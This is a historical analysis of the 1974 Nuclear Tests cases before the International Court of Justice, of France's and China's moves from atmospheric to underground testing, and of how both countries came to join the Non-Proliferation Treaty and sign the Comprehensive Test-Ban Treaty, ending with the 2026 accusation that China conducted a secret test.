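The dissenters had the stronger argument, especially about New Zealand. Kirk had written to Giscard d'Estaing on 11 June 1974 that New Zealand opposed testing in any environment, so a move underground did not give it everything it wanted. The majority's reading fits Australia better, since Murphy had said repeatedly that Australia would welcome an assurance. But Australia had also told the Court that it would not insist on an order if France agreed to stop testing after a declaration of illegality, so the declaration was evidently more than a step towards the order.

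However, a ruling on the law might have gone against the applicants. Gros, Petrén and Louis Ignacio-Pinto, all in the majority, saw no rule of international law forbidding the tests, and Isaac Forster thought the claim had been empty from the beginning. If four more of the fifteen judges had agreed with these four, the Court could have ruled that France had done nothing wrong. Instead, Australia and New Zealand received a binding French commitment that they had probably not expected the Court to find.

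### Whether France meant to bind itself

The embassy told New Zealand in its note that the 1974 tests would "normalement" (normally) be the last in the atmosphere, which left room for exceptions. Kirk replied the next day that this was not "an unqualified renunciation", and that France could give more assurance by joining the LTBT. Murphy told the Australian Senate in September that France's announcement of a plan to test underground was not a promise never to test above ground again.

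The Court held that the later statements had removed the qualification. Giscard d'Estaing had not repeated it in July, and in October the defence minister agreed when a questioner pointed out that he had left it out too. This is thin evidence for a permanent legal obligation. The defence minister had spoken only of 1975. The president had mentioned the end of the tests while explaining to reporters that his ministers knew his intentions, and the foreign minister had said what France was able to do next. These statements sound like a government describing its plans. The judges themselves had said that such statements called for a narrow reading, but they do not seem to have read these narrowly.

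French behaviour during the case also makes an intention to be bound less likely. France had just withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, and for eleven years it had refused to accept the LTBT, a treaty with the same content that it could have signed if it wanted to bind itself. Judges Gros and Petrén voted for the outcome but did not accept the reasoning, so at most seven of the fifteen judges supported the reasoning. Forster did not reject it, but he did not see the statements as a concession forced by the lawsuits, and he described the move to underground testing as a technical step that was due anyway.

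The Court's rule depended on whether France intended to be bound by its statements, not on what would be useful for other states, and the evidence of that intention was weak. The argument for treating the statements as binding is that governments rely on what a president says in public about a matter of this importance. Such announcements would be worth very little if France could declare its tests over, take the credit and then resume them at will.

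The obligation the Court found was stricter than the LTBT in one respect, because it had no withdrawal clause. If France had signed the treaty, as Kirk had advised, it would have gained a right to withdraw. But the judgment covered only the South Pacific, whereas the treaty applies everywhere, and it was unclear what might justify France in reconsidering.

### Whether the treaty's ban had become custom

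France was not a party to the LTBT, so no case against it could rest on the treaty. Australia had acknowledged this in notes to France from 1970 to 1972, saying that it would like to see the treaty "universally applied and accepted". The three original parties took the same view. A British minister told Parliament in July 1973 that France and China had declined to join and so were not bound, and all three governments were still urging them to do so. Gros called the treaty a "bi-polar statute", drawn up by the two leading powers and accepted by many others, but not binding on states that stayed outside it.

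New Zealand used the treaty differently, as evidence that international law outside the treaty had changed. More than a hundred states had accepted the ban. The General Assembly had passed resolutions against testing almost every year since 1957, and the Stockholm conference had passed another. New Zealand argued that growing knowledge of fallout had led governments to see atmospheric testing as unlawful, whichever state did it.

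Petrén gave the fullest answer. He thought the withdrawal clause showed that the signatories themselves did not believe customary law forbade atmospheric tests. This is a strong point, because a right to leave the treaty and test again would be of little use if customary law still prohibited the tests. He also thought General Assembly resolutions differed from legal protests by one state against another. Most countries that received fallout had never told the nuclear powers that the tests were illegal.

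Petrén found no proof that any state able to test in the atmosphere had refrained because it thought the law forbade it, and in 1974 he pointed to a large Chinese atmospheric explosion. Such proof was hard to find because nearly every country able to build a bomb had signed the treaty, and its restraint showed only that it was keeping its promise. Only countries outside the treaty could show what states believed the law required without it, and the most important of these were France and China.

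Gros added that Australia could not complain of conduct it had supported. Australia had assisted British atmospheric tests on its territory, and in March 1962 its external affairs minister said that the United States must be free to test in the atmosphere if the security of the free world required it. This record damaged Australia's moral position more than its legal one. New Zealand argued that the law had developed as governments learned more, and Australia's behaviour before the LTBT does not show what the law was ten years later.

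France had a further defence even if a custom had formed. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming is not bound by it. Both France and China had rejected the ban since before the treaty existed. In 1973, then, the ban was probably not yet custom, and even if it was, it probably did not bind France or China. The joint dissenters said only that New Zealand's arguments were serious enough to deserve a hearing.

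The case that customary international law forbids atmospheric nuclear tests has become much stronger since such tests ended in 1980, and France and China have both signed a ban on all nuclear explosions. But states may avoid atmospheric tests for practical rather than legal reasons, and no international court has ruled on the question.

### The attempt to reopen the case in 1995

In 1995 New Zealand used the safeguard in the 1974 judgment. On 13 June the French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight underground tests in the South Pacific, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995*. On 21 August New Zealand asked the Court to examine the situation, and Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia asked to take part.

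New Zealand argued that the basis of the judgment had changed, since it could not say that France had broken its promise, which concerned only atmospheric tests. The abstract of a law report on the case, *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (2021), describes an assumption in 1974 that underground testing carried no risk of contamination. New Zealand now feared that radioactive material would escape from the atolls into the sea.

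The Court dismissed the request on 22 September by twelve votes to three. It held that the 1974 judgment dealt only with atmospheric tests, so underground tests could not affect its basis. The text of that judgment supports this reading. The French statements that ended the first case had announced a move to underground testing, and France had been testing beneath the same atolls since 1975.

But New Zealand's original claim had covered any French test that caused fallout, and the Court itself had narrowed it to atmospheric tests. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, an article by a Cambridge international lawyer, criticizes the judges for keeping to that reading in 1995 despite what scientists had since learned about the dangers of underground testing. New Zealand could not start a new case on the wider question either, because France had withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction in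 January 1974.

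## Why France and China stopped testing in the atmosphere

France began looking for an underground test site in the Pacific in 1972, the year before Australia and New Zealand took it to court. The lawsuits therefore cannot have prompted the search, though they may have affected when France moved its tests underground and what it promised. China faced no lawsuit and less organized protest, and it stopped six years after France. Both governments gave up atmospheric tests only once they could continue testing underground.

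### The search for a place to drill

Georges Pompidou, who had succeeded de Gaulle as president in 1969, ordered the army in 1972 to find a place in the Pacific for underground tests, according to Burrows and colleagues. The army first tried Eiao, a small uninhabited island in the Marquesas. It drilled 1,000 metres into the basalt but found the rock too fragile. On 30 August 1973 the defence minister, Robert Galley, announced that France had chosen Fangataufa, one of the two atolls it already used.

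Galley spoke two months after the Court's interim order, which France was ignoring. The case may have encouraged the government to hurry or to make its plans public, but the search was already under way when the two countries sued. That timing is weaker evidence against the idea that protest in general forced the change, because in 1972 the UN environment conference passed its resolution on nuclear tests and McTaggart first sailed into the test zone. Burrows and colleagues give neither the month of Pompidou's order nor the reason for it, so he may have been responding to such protests.

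The French had contained explosions of up to 127 kt in tunnels dug into Algerian mountains, but the atolls of Fangataufa and Moruroa had no mountains. There they had to drill shafts into the volcanic rock beneath the coral, 500 to 1,200 metres deep depending on the yield. Workers lowered the device and the recording instruments into the flooded shaft in a steel tube more than 20 metres long, then plugged the shaft with cement and covered it with a concrete lid. After the explosion they drilled a second shaft at an angle to collect radioactive samples, which gave a more accurate measure of the yield.

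Jérôme Demoment, the head of the CEA's weapons division, testified under oath in 2025 that underground testing did not suit the high yields France needed to acquire thermonuclear weapons. France moved its tests underground in 1975, once its engineers had mastered drilling and measurement at depths of more than 1,000 metres (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2025).

The dates fit this account, but Demoment's division designed the devices and has an interest in presenting the atmospheric tests as unavoidable. Historians cannot easily check its account, because the division gives them no inventory of its archives. The historian Manatea Taiarui told the Assemblée nationale that in 2024 Mongin had sent him about thirty unpublished documents from the archives, so there is evidently more to find.

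### Warheads, weather and cost

The need for high yields explains the French tests up to 1971 better than the later ones. France exploded a 955 kt device in August 1971, but its three nuclear explosions in 1972 yielded only 0.5, 4 and 6 kt, far less than its largest tunnel tests in Algeria. France probably held the 1972 tests in the open air because it had no underground site ready in the Pacific, not because the devices required it.

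France may still have wanted to test a few larger devices in the atmosphere. In his June 1974 letter to the new French president, published by the International Court of Justice, Kirk mentioned reports that the coming series would include a high-yield explosion. A final summer of atmospheric tests gave France a chance to finish testing such devices before it moved to underground shafts, which limited the size of explosions. From 1975 to 1988, its underground tests in the Pacific reached at most 150 kt and averaged about 20 kt.

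By 1974, France was still developing nuclear weapons, but it had completed most of the work that required atmospheric tests and could do the rest underground. According to a document from the Australian case published by the International Court of Justice, development and testing could continue beyond 1975, and they did. France went on to conduct about three times as many tests in shafts as it had in the atmosphere (CEA, 2026).

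Cost does not explain the timing well, because underground testing became cheaper than atmospheric testing only some years after the move. The government may have foreseen the savings, but at first it paid more for underground tests.

Atmospheric tests also depended on the weather. According to Demoment, bad weather delayed 25 of the 41 nuclear explosions over Polynesia, sometimes for days, because the radioactive cloud was not supposed to pass over inhabited islands. In 1966 nearly 180 people worked on the weather forecasts. Tests in deep shafts did not depend on the wind, which gave France a good reason to switch once the shafts worked.

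### From Pompidou to Giscard d'Estaing

On 2 January 1974 Pompidou said that France would continue its Pacific tests, which he called lawful, harmless and vital to its defence. He did not mention underground testing, although drilling at Fangataufa had begun the year before. Some scientists thought that France could not have the equipment for underground tests ready much before 1976, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *France to continue tests; N.Z. in total dispute*.

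Pompidou died in April. Giscard d'Estaing, who won the election on 19 May, also intended to keep testing. The Press' *Pacific tests to go on* (1974), a dispatch from Paris the next day, reported that he would "definitely authorise" more tests as part of his support for an independent nuclear force. It did not specify whether the tests would be above or below ground.

On 8 June, less than three weeks after the election, Giscard d'Estaing's office announced that French testing would move underground. No president could have prepared a test site in that time, so he inherited the underground programme from Pompidou. He could decide when to make the switch and whether to announce it in advance.

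In its note to New Zealand, the French embassy presented the move as a result of the stage the weapons programme had reached, and conceded nothing about the danger of fallout. But it pointed out that, unlike in previous years, the president's office had told the press before the tests began, and it hoped that New Zealand would take the news into consideration. Giscard d'Estaing's government evidently wanted some credit abroad for a change that its weapons programme now allowed.

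France's assurance that it would stop testing in the atmosphere became firmer in July 1974. According to The Press' *Firmer test assurance* (1974), Kirk said Giscard d'Estaing's reply had made it "as certain as anybody could be" that this atmospheric series would be the last. The series ended in mid-September.

On 3 October 1974, a correspondent in Paris reported that the French government was still not ready to give an unequivocal assurance that it would stop testing in the atmosphere (The Press' *No test assurance* (1974)). French officials had spent many hours wording their foreign minister's statement to the United Nations, which did not rule out more atmospheric tests. The correspondent's impression was that the government wanted to move underground as soon as possible, but might return to the atmosphere if the military convinced it that this was necessary. The government had also ruled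 out signing the LTBT, which it considered misleading and ineffective as disarmament.

The dispatch is further evidence against the Court's finding that December that France meant to bind itself.

France exploded its first two devices beneath Fangataufa in 1975. In April 1976 Giscard d'Estaing told New Zealand's new prime minister, Robert Muldoon, that France would conduct no more atmospheric tests in the Pacific (The Press' *Promise on tests* (1976)). He would not say when the underground tests would end. The French apparently avoided an unqualified promise to stop atmospheric testing until they knew that testing in shafts worked, though by 1976 the International Court of Justice had also declared that France was already bound to stop.

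### What protest contributed

Greenpeace's *France Ends Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* credits "a few activists on a boat" with stopping the tests. It says that the presence of McTaggart, one of the activists, forced France to halt a test in 1972, and that photographs of his beating in 1973 brought more criticism. In 1974 a French court decided partly in his favour, and France announced the end of its atmospheric programme the same year. McTaggart embarrassed the government, but the timing does not show that he changed its policy, and France had begun looking for an underground site by 1972.

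French leaders had been hearing objections for a decade. Regnault (2005), in *The Nuclear Issue in the South Pacific*, recounts that de Gaulle attributed New Zealand's protests to "old spinsters' societies" and noted that neither New Zealand nor Australia had complained to Washington, London or Moscow about their tests. The Chilean Senate later condemned the French tests as a threat to neighbouring countries, and Peru threatened to break off diplomatic relations. Opposition from these governments made testing more politically damaging, although de Gaulle had been willing to accept the damage.

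Polynesians protested least during the years when the tests polluted most. Meltz explains in CNRS Le Journal's *Un dictionnaire franco-tahitien du nucléaire en Polynésie* that the economic boom quieted early opposition. About 10,000 Polynesians worked directly for the test centre over three decades, in a territory that had 80,000 people in the 1960s, and the jobs paid much better than other work there. La Vie des idées (2022), using research directed by Meltz and Alexis Vrignon, describes how the centre spread wage labour and a consumer society. Local hostility revived only in the later 1970s, after France had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

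There is better evidence that foreign pressure had influenced France once before, in Algeria, where it helped push French tests underground in 1961. Mongin told the Assemblée nationale that the internal debate preceding this move began in the summer of 1958. But France resumed atmospheric testing in 1966, when it wanted higher yields, despite the protests.

The protests continued after 1975, but France went on testing underground. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, killing one person on board. That year, South Pacific governments concluded the Treaty of Rarotonga, which made their region a nuclear-free zone. France did not sign the treaty's protocols until 1996. Foreign opposition was thus more effective when France had another way to test than when it was asked to stop testing altogether.

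François Mitterrand's presidency is another reason not to give the 1974 change of president too much weight. Regnault told the Assemblée nationale that Mitterrand had promised to stop the nuclear programme when he ran against de Gaulle in 1965. South Pacific countries welcomed his election in 1981, but by then he thought that giving up any existing means of defence would mean giving up French independence, and he kept the test centre open.

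### China's last atmospheric tests

China first tested underground in September 1969, but for the next eleven years it still did most of its testing in the atmosphere. Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* lists 27 tests through 1980, 23 of them above ground, which leaves four underground. Makhijani and Ruff (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing*, count 22 underground tests in all, so China carried out most of them after 1980.

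China kept testing in the atmosphere for thirteen years after it acquired a hydrogen bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes the test of 17 June 1967 as the culmination of the effort to build one. China's largest explosion, of 4 Mt, took place in November 1976 and may have tested a warhead for the DF-5, an intercontinental missile.

High yields cannot explain all the later atmospheric tests either. According to Akarinohon's *Chinese Nuclear Weapon Tests*, China exploded an 11 kt device in the atmosphere on 15 March 1978. Seven months later it tested a 3.4 kt device in an underground shaft. Like France in 1972, China was still testing devices in the atmosphere that were small enough to test underground, perhaps because atmospheric testing was easier or because it had few shafts ready.

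China conducted its last atmospheric test on 16 October 1980. EBSCO's *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* records that this was 22 months after the previous one, on 14 December 1978. China carried out five tests in the following five years, none above 15 kt. Its first very large underground test was in May 1992, and the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) puts the yield at between 660 kt and 1 Mt.

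China therefore went without megaton tests for more than a decade rather than simply moving them underground, which suggests that it no longer needed them urgently. Its designers were also trying to make warheads smaller and lighter, and much of that work could have relied on small explosions. According to CISAC's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), Zhang's history of the tests gives new details about the effort to shrink warheads.

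Politics may also have mattered. Mao's death in September 1976 did not end atmospheric testing, since the 4 Mt test came two months later. Deng Xiaoping, who became China's dominant leader at the end of 1978, wanted better relations with the West, and open-air explosions were an embarrassment. But little public evidence shows how his government decided to stop.

China made no public commitment to stop atmospheric testing until 21 March 1986, more than five years after its last such test. The premier, Zhao Ziyang, said that day that China had held no atmospheric tests for many years and would hold no more. France, by contrast, announced its move to underground testing before it had exploded anything beneath the atolls.

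### Outside pressure in the two cases

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First underground test | November 1961 | September 1969 |
| First full hydrogen bomb test | August 1968 | June 1967 |
| Atmospheric tests | 50 | 23 |
| Last atmospheric test | September 1974 | October 1980 |
| Court case | Yes | No |

China gave up atmospheric testing without facing a lawsuit or a protest campaign like the one against France, so a nuclear power could stop without such pressure. The campaign may still have brought the French decision forward, since France stopped six years after its first hydrogen bomb test and China thirteen years after its own.

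The difference could also come from the pace of the two programmes. The French figure includes five safety trials, but even without them France carried out about twice as many atmospheric tests as China, in less time. If each country stopped once it had learned enough from its tests, China would have needed more years because it tested less often.

China is also an imperfect comparison because it faced outside pressure. After France moved its tests underground, China was the only country still testing in the atmosphere. Its leaders may have disliked that isolation even though no one could take them to court.

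By the time they stopped testing in the atmosphere, both countries had a working underground method and had already tested their largest bombs. For France, the method probably made it possible to stop in 1974, while protest probably affected how publicly the government committed itself to ending the tests. Protest may also have led France to start looking for an underground site, but that depends on why Pompidou gave his order in 1972.

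## How France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the comprehensive ban

France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. For decades both had rejected such agreements, arguing that they protected the American and Soviet monopoly. The NPT required little of them, since it recognized both as nuclear-weapon states and let them keep their arsenals, but the CTBT forbids all nuclear explosions, so they had to give up testing altogether. Neither has joined the 1963 test ban, though it forbids less than the CTBT does.

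### Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so the treaty discriminated in their favour.

France refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a note the French foreign ministry sent to its embassies, described the treaty as a joint American and Soviet effort to keep the world balance under their control, and said it would "consolidate nuclear monopolies" without disarming anyone. The ministry observed that practically the only countries taking on commitments were those without nuclear weapons, and said that France would not try to influence their decisions. It did not claim that the treaty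 would place any burden on France.

Some French officials wanted the treaty to succeed. Summaries that the Wilson Center published with the ministry's note describe a February 1967 memorandum by Francis Perrin of the CEA. He thought opposition to the treaty inside the government mainly served to justify the French bomb after the fact. He worried more that West Germany might build its own arsenal and end France's political dominance among the six members of the European Communities. Perrin did not advise signing, but he wanted France to declare publicly that it would not help other countries get the bomb. On 12 June 1968 the French delegate told the UN General Assembly that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did.

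France could make that promise because it had no wish to give nuclear weapons to other countries. It could not have promised to behave like a party to the LTBT, because it was about to test a hydrogen bomb over Fangataufa.

China was more hostile and denounced the NPT much as it had denounced the LTBT. It also objected to the accompanying Security Council resolution, which offered some protection to countries without nuclear weapons. Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council, so the resolution appeared to be aimed at Beijing. Yet the treaty would have served one of China's aims in 1963, which was to keep India from getting the bomb.

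### What had changed by 1992

France announced in June 1991 that it would join the NPT and did so in August 1992. China announced its decision two months after France but joined first, in March 1992.

Yost, an American specialist on French defence policy, describes the French accession in *Nuclear Debates in France* (1994) as a notable change in diplomacy but not in what France did. By its own account, France had kept its 1968 promise, so it had little to change. It took a more practical step in September 1991, when it announced that countries buying French nuclear technology would have to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

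The end of the Cold War removed the main French objection. De Gaulle had refused to endorse a world run by Washington and Moscow, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. French officials were also more worried about new nuclear states. The CEA attributes this change to the North Korean programme and to the discovery by inspectors, after the Gulf War of 1991, that Iraq had evaded the NPT while a member.

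The French foreign ministry had once complained about a nuclear monopoly, but by July 1993 it was defending one that included France. In a telegram that month, which the CEA reproduces, the ministry argued that the only reason to stop testing was to keep "threshold" countries, those close to a bomb, from acquiring one. Unless these countries were bound too, it said, "legitimate nuclear powers" would be giving up their rights while others continued in secret.

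There is less evidence about China's reasons. The usual explanation is that it wanted to restore its standing after June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing and Western governments imposed sanctions. Joining the NPT was an easy way to appear responsible, because China could keep its weapons. The French announcement had also left China as the only recognized nuclear power that had not agreed to join. This explanation fits the timing, but there is little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders were thinking.

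The NPT never required France or China to stop building or testing weapons, so they could have joined in 1968 without any military loss. The well-developed arsenals they had by the time they joined therefore do not explain the timing.

### The French moratorium

On 8 April 1992 the French prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, announced that President Mitterrand had suspended nuclear testing for the rest of the year. Mitterrand wrote to the leaders of the other four nuclear powers the same day. He told President George Bush that he might reverse the decision if other countries did not follow. Moscow had already announced a halt in October 1991, and the United States and Britain stopped later in 1992.

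China continued testing. After its test on 5 October 1993, Mitterrand said that France would resume testing only if countries other than China did. He was willing to tolerate China's tests as long as the larger powers held back, much as the original parties had tolerated French and Chinese tests after 1963.

Many French politicians and weapons experts thought Mitterrand had stopped testing too soon. Opponents accused him of courting environmentalist voters and of wanting a Nobel Peace Prize. In December 1993 a committee of the National Assembly called it "indisputable" that France needed about 20 more tests. Engineers would use about ten to develop two new warheads and the rest to calibrate a system for simulating explosions. Some experts doubted that even 50 tests would be enough if a ban lasted more than a decade. The defence minister, François Léotard, told deputies that France needed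 nine or ten years and some more tests to match American simulation, and would not join a ban until then. Mitterrand ordered the engineers to manage without tests and predicted that his successor would not resume them.

### The last French tests

Jacques Chirac succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, and on 13 June he announced a final series of up to eight underground tests. The first took place on 5 September, while New Zealand was trying to reopen its old case at the International Court of Justice.

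Dejevsky (1995) wrote in *How France lost the battle of Mururoa Atoll*, a dispatch for The Independent, that Chirac's government had badly misjudged the reaction to its planned nuclear tests. The announcement came just before the tenth anniversary of the sinking of the Rainbow Warrior and the fiftieth of the bombing of Hiroshima. French commandos then used force against Greenpeace's new ship. Consumers abroad boycotted French goods, and the plans strengthened demands for independence in French Polynesia. The defence minister, Charles Millon, pointed out that Mitterrand had carried out 86 tests.

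Opinion in France had changed as well. A clear majority still supported the nuclear deterrent, but more than 60 per cent thought resuming testing was a mistake. Even some ministers seemed reluctant to defend the decision in public.

France carried out the sixth and last test of the series on 27 January 1996. Two days later Chirac announced on television that French testing had ended for good, and said the series had given the country "lasting, reliable and modern defence". Protest may have persuaded him to cancel the two remaining tests, or the engineers may already have had the data they wanted. He had said from the start that he would sign the comprehensive ban once the series was over.

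### Simulation and American help

Simulation replaces a full nuclear explosion with computer models and laboratory experiments. Engineers use the models to calculate how a warhead behaves and ages, and check parts of the calculation in experiments that release no fission energy. One French machine focuses 176 laser beams on a target about a millimetre across to reproduce the pressures and temperatures inside a weapon. Results from real explosions show whether the models can predict a complete detonation.

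The CEA began preparing for this in 1991 and officially launched the programme in April 1996. France signed the CTBT only five months later, so it cannot have had the finished system Léotard wanted. It had the data from its last tests and a plan for using them, and took the risk that these would not be enough.

American help seems to have mattered less to the decision, although the evidence is thin. Yost reported in 1994 that some observers expected France to ask for American data, lasers and computers as a condition for accepting a ban. But much of the French defence establishment, like de Gaulle before it, did not want France to become as dependent on the United States as Britain was. Even those who saw a benefit in American help wanted France to run a few tests first to check its own methods, in case an agreement with Washington ran into trouble. Some also suspected that the Americans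 wanted a ban to preserve their lead.

### How small an explosion to allow

Negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by the British disarmament group ACRONYM, covers the negotiations to October 1995. By the end of the first year, the draft contained more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed words.

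The hardest question was whether a ban on all tests should cover very small ones. All five nuclear powers wanted to continue some kind of testing, which they said would help keep their existing weapons safe and reliable. Critics feared it would also help them design new ones. According to ACRONYM's figures, the five disagreed about how large the permitted tests could be.

| | Largest explosion it reportedly wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
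|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | 40–50 kg |
| Russia | At least 10 tons |
| France | 100–300 tons |
| China | Several hundred tons |

The Americans could learn a good deal from tiny explosions because they had the best instruments, and the others wanted higher limits to make up for this. Officially, China took the strictest position of the five and opposed any release of nuclear energy. ACRONYM thought this was mainly a tactic to prevent a limit of a few kilograms, which would have suited only the United States.

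The timing of the NPT conference also mattered. In the spring of 1995, members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return for extending it. On 6 April, just before the conference, France and Britain gave up their demand that the ban allow occasional safety tests. The conference extended the NPT indefinitely and called for a test ban by 1996. Afterward, the US Department of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff began pressing for the ban to allow tests of up to 500 tons.

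On 10 August 1995, during the protests over Moruroa, France backed a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. President Bill Clinton did the same the next day. A panel of experts had advised him that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep American weapons safe. Britain followed in September and Russia in October.

Chirac later claimed that France had probably been the first to propose this "zero option", and the CEA describes the French position as maximalist, but ACRONYM attributes the decision to mounting international pressure over the new tests. ACRONYM's explanation is more convincing, since France had reportedly wanted a far higher limit than the United States or Britain and changed its position two months after announcing the tests. The protesters probably helped to produce a stricter treaty, although they did not stop the tests.

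The negotiators adopted an Australian text that bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining a nuclear explosion. They also kept the LTBT's ban on helping other countries with forbidden explosions, as the full text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows.

### "Peaceful" explosions and China's last test

China held out longest for a right to carry out nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as mining and construction. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried this and found that the contamination, cost and danger outweighed the benefits. As in 1963, nobody could be sure that such explosions had no military value.

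The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, cited Article V of the NPT, which promised other countries the benefits of peaceful explosions. Australia and 40 other members answered that those benefits had never appeared. Some negotiators suspected that China was stalling until the American elections of November 1996, hoping that a Republican president would reject the treaty and take the blame.

China gave way before then and accepted a compromise. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes the terms, under which any party can ask a review conference, held every ten years, to consider allowing underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The treaty has never entered into force, so no such conference has met.

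China carried out its last declared test on 29 July 1996 and promised the same day to stop testing from 30 July. In a statement that its UN ambassador circulated (Qin, 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*), the government said that China had built a "capable and effective" nuclear force for self-defence. It described the moratorium as a response to countries without nuclear weapons and a step towards disarmament.

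The statement repeated several demands from Zhou Enlai's 1963 plan, calling on nuclear powers to bring home weapons kept abroad, respect nuclear-free zones and negotiate the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. China's declared principles had changed much less than its need for tests. In 1963 it had offered these measures instead of a partial ban, but now it stopped testing without waiting for anyone to accept them.

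### Whether holdouts join once they have finished testing

The simplest explanation is that France and China accepted a ban once they no longer needed what it banned. The order of events supports this for the CTBT, since each country held a last series of tests, declared its arsenal adequate and then signed.

But the treaty also influenced when France and China finished testing. Both governments knew that negotiators were aiming to finish it in 1996, so they had to hold any further tests quickly. A French parliamentary committee had wanted about 20 more tests, but Chirac planned no more than eight and held six.

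The explanation doesn't account well for France and China's decision to join the NPT, because the treaty did not ban them from testing. Status and the end of the Cold War explain that decision better.

It is harder to explain why France and China have not joined the LTBT. France has not needed atmospheric tests since 1974, nor China since 1980. The treaty is in force, unlike the CTBT, so joining would add a legal obligation without weakening either country militarily. Perhaps they see no point in joining, since both have accepted a wider ban. They would also be entering a treaty they had denounced, and on unequal terms, because only the original parties can veto amendments. A government seems able to join a test ban once it no longer needs the tests, but it still has to want something from the treaty.

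Ratification shows the same thing. France and Britain ratified the CTBT together in 1998, and France finished dismantling its Pacific test centre that August. The CEA says that no other nuclear-weapon state has dismantled all its test facilities. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country and is the best equipped to do without them, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Republican senators argued that the ban would make it harder to modernize the arsenal and that other countries could cheat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

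### Forty-four vetoes

The LTBT needed only three ratifications to enter into force, but the CTBT needs 44, one from each country listed in its second annex. These are the countries that took part in the Geneva conference and had nuclear reactors.

ACRONYM counted a dozen proposals for this rule in the early drafts. Some required only a certain number of ratifications, while the strictest required every state with nuclear facilities to join. France had insisted that a ban would make sense only if it also covered the threshold countries, and Yost expected France to demand that they join before the treaty took effect. The strict rule protects each nuclear power from being bound while a rival remains free to test, but it also lets any of the 44 keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

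India was the most important objector in 1996. It opposed any reference to the NPT in the text and wanted the ban tied to nuclear disarmament. Like France and China in 1963, it complained that the treaty left the large arsenals in place. The Geneva conference could act only by consensus and failed to reach one in August, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. This got around India's refusal in Geneva, but India could still block the treaty's entry into force because it was on the list of 44.

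India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the comprehensive ban. North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018. India and Pakistan have observed moratoria since 1998 and still have not signed, so a country that stops testing does not always join the ban soon afterward.

These three countries cannot join the NPT as France and China did, because they tested after the cut-off date of January 1967. They could join as full members only by giving up their weapons. The CTBT does not require that, so India could sign it and keep its arsenal, but it would give up testing without gaining the recognized status that France and China already had.

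Six other countries on the list have signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that Russian officials justified the withdrawal by citing the American failure to ratify for more than two decades. Because the rule requires all nine missing countries to ratify, each can cite the other eight as a reason to wait.

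The ban has still had a considerable effect. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it. North Korea was then the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. An international monitoring system is already operating, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### The accusations against China

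In February 2026 an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States also accuses Russia of secret tests.

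DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. In rock like that at Lop Nur, this might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion could then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

The monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs it. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so Floyd (2026) said that the data could not establish their cause with confidence. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal that could be consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

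China denies the accusation and says that the United States wants a pretext to resume its own tests. Ambassador Li Song argued in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) that the monitoring results "fully" proved the charge groundless. The results do not prove this, because the system cannot reliably identify explosions this small. The United States has not proved its case either, and China can point to a motive for the accusation, since in October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

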